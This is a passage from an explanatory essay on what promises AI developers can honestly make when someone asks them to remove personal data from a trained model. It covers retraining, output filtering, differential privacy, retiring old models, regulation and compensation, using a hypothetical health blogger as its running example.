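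| Bounded influence | "Apart from a tiny chance of failure, no single passage of about 750 words can make any answer more than 7.4 times as likely. This limit doesn't cover your blog as a whole." | "Mathematics guarantees that our model can't reveal anything about you." |
| Retraining by a date | "By 30 September we will replace this model with one trained from scratch without the posts we found." | "We will unlearn your data by 30 September." |
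| Withdrawal of old versions | "On 30 September we will switch off the old model and delete our copies of its weights. We can't delete copies that other people have downloaded." | "The old model no longer exists." |

A promise not to collect the blog again has to cover data that the developer gets from other companies. OpenAI lets website owners exclude its crawler, GPTBot, by editing a standard file called robots.txt, but it also trains on data from partners. Dorota doesn't run the site that hosts her blog, so the host would have to edit the file for her. The host's server logs would then show whether the crawler had come back. The logs are unusually good evidence because they don't come from the developer, but they can't show whether it got the posts elsewhere. Other people's copies are also a gap. As HmbBfDI points out, a person's objection to Meta's training doesn't cover photographs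 of them on someone else's account, so they have to ask the account's owner to object or delete the photographs.

Before deleting the posts from its training data, the developer should send Dorota a list of their web addresses. She can then check whether it missed any, and she will have evidence that it trained on them, which may be hard to get later. An auditor could compare the dataset's fingerprints from before and after the deletion.

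The phrase "the next model" is vague. Anthropic's wording excludes training that has already started, so anyone who opts out the day after a long run begins has to wait for the run after it. A new model can also retain information from an old one if the developer starts from the old weights or trains on text the old model generated. OpenAI increasingly uses synthetic data in training, and may generate some of it with its own models. To keep this promise properly, a developer should therefore name the run, start it with random weights, and check any synthetic text for Dorota's details. As evidence, it can provide the run's list of sources and a record of the starting weights.

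A developer can realistically promise to block outputs only if people use the model through the developer's own service. The filter has to work when users rephrase a question and when the chatbot searches the web, where it might find her blog. The developer can support the promise by testing the filter. If none of 3,000 test prompts reveals her disease, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 prompts of the same kind would. (With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of tests.) Someone trying to get round the filter will write other kinds of prompts, so the developer should also say what kinds it tried.

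A developer can bound one record's influence on a large model only by training it with differential privacy. It can then publish ε, δ, the training code and, most importantly, what it counted as one record. The wording in the table uses VaultGemma's figures.

Retraining by a date requires the developer to find her posts, keep the rest of the data and reserve the computing time. The date should allow for the longest possible wait. Suppose the developer starts a run every 26 weeks and each run takes seven. A request that arrives just before a run starts takes seven weeks to fulfil, and one that arrives just after takes 33. The average is 20 weeks. A promise of "within eight months" is safe because it covers the longest wait, but "within two months" would be false for most people. A training log that an auditor can replay would be good evidence that the developer kept its promise.

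The new model does little for Dorota if customers go on using the old one. In November 2025, the song-generation service Suno settled a copyright suit brought by the record company Warner. The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* reports that the settlement committed Suno to launch licensed models and retire its existing ones. Suno had trained those on tens of millions of songs, some of them copyrighted. It replaced them with v6 ten months after the settlement (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno launches v6 AI music models*, 2026). *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music* reports Suno's statement that it trained v6 from scratch on different data, consisting of licensed recordings and data from its users.

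So a company can replace a commercial model if it has a strong enough reason, and Suno's reason was a lawsuit from one of the world's largest record companies. But "retire" could mean only that customers can't use the old models, while Suno keeps the weights. Customers can't see whether a company has deleted a model it no longer offers. And if the user data includes songs that people made with the old models, v6 may have learned indirectly from the copyrighted recordings.

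The seven promises are only roughly in order of strength, and a stronger one doesn't include the weaker ones. For example, a developer could retrain without Dorota's posts and then collect them again for the following model. The best realistic reply to her today would be a promise to delete the posts the developer can find, skip her blog in future, leave her posts out of the next training run, and filter the current model until the new one replaces it. The developer would also have to tell her that the current model was trained on her posts and will stay in use until then.

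### What to decide before training

By the time Dorota writes, the developer has already made the choices that determine which of these promises it can keep.

The drug company should have told her, before she agreed, that she could withdraw her genotype file but perhaps not its effect on a finished model. Such a warning belongs beside the consent button, because someone who finds it on a help page after changing their mind can no longer act on it. After the ICO pressed LinkedIn on similar issues, the company gave people clearer information, a simpler way to object and more time to do so. In a September 2025 update to *Our statement on changes to LinkedIn AI data policy* (2024), the ICO added that companies should have effective safeguards in place before training on personal data. But more time helps only people who know they can object, and a developer that scrapes blogs usually has no direct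 way to tell the bloggers.

The developer also has to decide how closely to track its sources. For each record it could note the web address, the date, the permission it relied on and the training runs that used it. With these notes it could find Dorota's posts in an afternoon. An index of addresses and fingerprints also poses less privacy risk than a second copy of everything people wrote, and few employees need access to it.

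Developers can put sensitive data into a part of the system that they can remove or retrain separately. The Trichordist suggests that before musicians license a recording, they ask whether the company will keep it in a separate training set, whether anyone independent has tested the removal process, and what happens and who pays if removal fails. A hospital that shares patients' records could ask the same questions. Developers often refuse to retrain because of the cost, so the question about payment may matter most. A contract could require them to set the money aside in advance.

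The surest choice is to leave the data out before training. Developers often say that one person's record hardly affects a large model. If so, leaving it out would hardly make the model worse, whereas removing it afterwards may mean repeating the whole training run. The argument is weaker for whole categories of data. A model that never trained on any patient's blog might know much less about living with bowel disease, and so be less useful to other patients. A developer could respond by asking patient groups for posts whose authors agree to permanent use.

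### Should regulators require a result or a process?

A regulator could order that a record's influence be removed and let the developer choose the method. Such an order targets the outcome people want and rewards developers who find a cheaper way to achieve it. But nobody can confirm the removal by inspecting the finished weights, and a model can pass many tests when the record's influence is only hidden. Careless developers would therefore certify removal more readily than careful ones. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025), which is mainly about the EU's AI Act, calls on researchers and policymakers to settle open technical and legal questions so that unlearning can help companies comply.

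The regulator could instead require a documented process, in which the developer searches for the record, deletes it, retrains by a certain date, withdraws the old model and keeps logs of each step. An inspector can check all of this. But if the rule doesn't specify the method, a company could use gradient ascent, document every step, and still leave Dorota's posts recoverable.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission required LinkedIn to report, within five months of starting to train on people's data, on how effective and appropriate its safeguards were. This is better than a bare list of safeguards, but LinkedIn assesses itself, and any data it uses before the report is finished may already have influenced a model.

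Regulators would do best to require a process known to remove a record's influence. The obvious choice is retraining from scratch without the record, and the rule could allow other methods once they have matched it in independent tests. If a test finds traces of Dorota's blog in the developer's own model, the developer should have to do more, but passing such a test shouldn't count as proof of removal.

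### Paying people when reversal is impossible

When nobody can reverse the inclusion of a record, for example because thousands of people have downloaded the weights, money is the obvious substitute. The GDPR already lets people claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation, but this doesn't help someone whose data a company used lawfully.

Artists who agree to take part in Suno's licensing deal with the music distributor Believe will be paid, according to Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models*. But who should be paid when music is licensed is still in dispute. The American Federation of Musicians wants consent, credit and compensation for session musicians on recordings that labels license to AI companies. The Trichordist explains that a label that owns the copyright in a recording doesn't necessarily own the performers' rights in their voices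 and identities.

If a developer paid people in proportion to the text they supplied, Dorota would get almost nothing. Suppose she wrote 300 posts of 500 tokens each, or 150,000 tokens. That is one part in 100 million of a training set of 15 trillion tokens. If the developer shared out $1 billion, she would receive $10.

Dorota's loss could be far larger if a chatbot revealed her disease to an employer. Compensation for personal data should therefore depend mainly on harm, not on how much the data contributed to the model. She would still struggle to prove that the employer learned this from the chatbot and not from her blog. A law could help by putting the burden of proof on the developer once she shows that its chatbot reveals the information.

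Paying compensation also shouldn't entitle a developer to keep using her data, so an award should come with a duty to exclude it from the next model.

### Does honesty make irreversible use acceptable?

A serious objection to this candour is that if the law requires only an honest warning, a developer can announce that training is permanent and then train on whatever it likes. Something like this happened with Meta. On the day Meta planned to start training, the Hamburg authority told users that they could object to future training but couldn't undo past training. It also told them that Meta was training on their conversations with its chatbots and that they had no way to object to this.

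False reassurance would be worse, because it doesn't make training more reversible and takes away people's reason to refuse while they still can. But a warning alone shouldn't make permanent use acceptable. A developer that admits it can't remove a record should need a better reason to include it. When a regulator weighs a developer's legitimate interest against the interests of the people in the data, it could count permanence against the developer. For health and genetic data, the regulator could require either explicit consent to permanent use or a system from which the developer can remove the data. A politician's published speeches would need much less protection.

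This would penalise honest developers if others could avoid the stricter rules by exaggerating what they can undo. Regulators would therefore have to make developers show they can remove data before training on it, for example by retraining a smaller version of the model before a set deadline. A developer that couldn't do this would have had to leave out Dorota's health posts or ask her first.
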